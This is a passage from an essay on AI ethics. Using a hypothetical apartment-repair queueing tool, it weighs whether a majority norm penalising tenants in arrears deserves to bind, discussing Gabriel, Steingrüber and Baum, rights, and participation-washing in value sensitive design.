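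Third, the norm may deserve to bind because people disagree about morality and need a fair way to settle on rules. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason, so an AI system built on that theory would impose one group's values on others. He therefore thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse. He considers principles that people already accept for different reasons, those they would choose without knowing their own position in society, and those they adopt by voting and discussion.

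This supports using a fair procedure, but the norm about debtors may not have come from one. It may have spread by gossip. Fair procedures can also disagree. In a vote, the rule would presumably pass by 320 to 80. Now imagine that the tenants choose from behind a veil of ignorance, John Rawls's device for stopping people from favouring themselves. Nobody knows whether they will be in arrears, but everyone knows that the chance is one in ten. The average wait is five days with or without the rule, so the rule offers them nothing on average and adds a risk of waiting 14 days. Anyone who thinks the last nine days without heating are worse than the first few would reject it. (They might accept the rule if it persuaded enough people to pay that the landlord could hire another plumber.)

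Gabriel might prefer one procedure to the other, but he would need a moral argument for that preference. His approach already begins from the moral premise that people are free and equal. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since past societies accepted serious injustices.

### Democratic justification

Steingrüber and Baum examine a fourth candidate, that a democratic process justifies the rules it produces. Nobody can prove that a system's rules are morally correct, which leaves a "justificatory gap". Giving everyone affected a say is supposed to fill that gap with a political justification.

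They think the most promising version of this argument is about coercion. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat, the people who wrote its rules may be restricting what its user can do. To show that this calls for democracy and not just for better experts, a defender has to establish four claims:

1. A system's rules can coerce the people who use it.
2. That coercion would otherwise be unjustified.
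3. A democratic process would justify it.
4. Experts acting alone could neither prevent nor justify it.

The first claim depends on what alternatives people have. A user who can easily buy the meat herself, or switch to another assistant, isn't coerced. If the tool puts a tenant with savings last, he can pay a plumber himself. A tenant who is behind on rent because she lost her job probably can't, so the tool has the most power over the people the norm disadvantages.

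The second claim is in some tension with the starting point. If people are so uncertain about morality, they need to explain why they are sure that coercion is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that people may be more certain of some moral claims than of others. That seems plausible, but a debtor could use the same reasoning to argue that leaving a family without heating is obviously wrong, whatever the result of the vote.

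The third claim runs into the bootstrapping problem. The association must decide who votes and how before it can hold a vote, and those rules need a justification too. If subletters can't vote, they can object to the procedure as well as the result. The association could look for rules that everyone accepts, but these may be too vague to be useful, such as "repairs should be fair".

The fourth claim is doubtful because experts have other options. They could use a decision rule for moral uncertainty, which weights each moral view by how plausible it is. They could also prevent the coercion by making sure people have a choice of systems. For example, the landlord could let anyone whom the tool delays book an approved plumber and add the cost to their account.

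Steingrüber and Baum conclude that relying on experts alone or the public alone may not be enough. They suggest combining expert judgement with public participation in at least some settings, along with safeguards against AI monopolies. On the estate, tenants might list the reasons that matter for the queue, and a heating engineer might add dangers they had missed. But someone still has to decide how much each reason counts, and the tenants and the debtors disagree about that.

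### Four answers about the debtors

The association could respond to the norm in at least four ways:

| Answer | Debtor without heating in January | Debtor with a dripping tap | Who makes the difficult judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the norm | Waits longer | Waits longer | The tenants |
| Follow it within rights | Doesn't wait longer | Waits longer | Whoever lists the rights |
| Follow it only if those it disadvantages could accept it | Doesn't wait longer | Waits longer only if she could pay | Whoever decides what people could accept |
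| Treat it as evidence | Probably doesn't wait longer | Depends on what the rule achieves | Whoever weighs the evidence |

Following the norm is simple and respects what the tenants said. But the same principle would require the tool to put subletting families last if most tenants wanted that, and few people would accept the principle once they saw this consequence.

Rights would limit what the majority can do. Gabriel thinks human rights are a promising basis for AI because people from many traditions support them for different reasons. He notes that negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, have wider support than positive rights, such as a right to shelter or health care, but give less guidance. A right to a heated flat is positive because it requires someone to repair the heating, so the association would be relying on the more controversial kind. It could still adopt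 such a right explicitly, and local law may already require the repair, but rights give very little guidance about the dripping tap.

The test of acceptability has to be what people could reasonably accept. If it were what they do accept, anyone who lost out under a rule could veto it, including the man who expects to get a plumber by shouting. A tenant who can pay but won't has no strong grounds to object to waiting longer for a new washer, but a tenant who lost her job does, because the wait won't help her pay. This seems the fairest of the four answers, but the tool would need information on why each household is in arrears, and many tenants would rather wait than explain.

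The debtors' own opinions help only a little. If 25 of the 40 say the rule is fair, some of them may be too embarrassed to say otherwise, and the other 15 may still have a reasonable complaint.

Treating the norm as evidence is the most flexible answer. The consultant can give the norm weight because tenants know the estate, and because people may stop cooperating with a queue they think is unfair. But whoever weighs the norm can always decide that other considerations outweigh it, so the association should state in advance what would count against it, such as a fault that endangers health or no improvement in rent payments after a winter.

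A combination looks most defensible. The tool should ignore arrears when a fault is dangerous. For minor faults, it should give the norm some weight, but only after the members have voted for it and only if a debtor can ask for an exception. This gives the majority less than it wants. It also lets some people who could pay avoid the rule, which is probably better than punishing people who can't.

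The choice among the four answers often won't matter. Under all of them, the tool could fix a cold flat before a dripping tap, because the norm is widely shared and protects people from harm, and the person with the tap loses very little by waiting. The missing premise matters most when a norm helps most people but harms a few.

### Consultation after the decision

The consultant's report can be a reason to adopt a rule, but it can also give authority to a rule that somebody has already chosen. Suppose the landlord decided in March that debtors would wait 14 days, and bought software to impose the delay. In May he hires the consultant to hold three workshops, where she asks how the tool should tell debtors about the delay, but nobody asks whether there should be one. In June he announces a tool "designed with tenants". When a debtor complains, he can answer that her neighbours were involved,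 which turns her dispute with him into a dispute with them.

Mona Sloane and colleagues call this kind of practice participation-washing. Abeba Birhane and colleagues warn that organisations can co-opt participation, and think it important to ask who mainly benefits from it. Accurate methods don't prevent this. If the consultant has measured the norm carefully, her report is more useful to the landlord than a sloppy one, even though it didn't influence his decision.

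Some evidence suggests that stakeholders in VSD projects rarely get to respond to how designers use their answers. VSD is meant to be iterative, but of the 37 studies Cociancig and Heuer reviewed that applied it to AI, only one reported repeating any phase of the design. Some teams may have gone back to their stakeholders without reporting it. But even when designers act in good faith, people who are consulted only once, at the start, can't correct the result.

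A simple test is to ask the landlord, before the workshops, what the tenants could say that would make him drop the rule. If he can't think of anything, he should call the workshops information meetings, because they aren't a consultation about the rule. If he can, he should write down his answer and give the tenants the power to hold him to it. They would need the power to put questions on the agenda, see the draft rules, reject the tool entirely, and switch it off later if it does harm.

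If the households have real power over the outcome, their participation isn't just for show. But the rule could still be unfair, because 320 households could use that power against the other 80. The debtors therefore need some protection that doesn't depend on winning a vote, such as an appeal to someone outside the estate.

The association may also have less power than it thought. University of Hamburg's *Newly published* (2021) describes a paper by Mattis Jacobs and colleagues on how the distribution of power among those involved in a technology makes VSD difficult to apply. If a software company controls the ranking and has a contract only with the landlord, the members could vote to exempt heating faults and see no change in the queue. Before the consultant interviews anyone, the members should get the landlord to put the members' right to change the rules into that contract.
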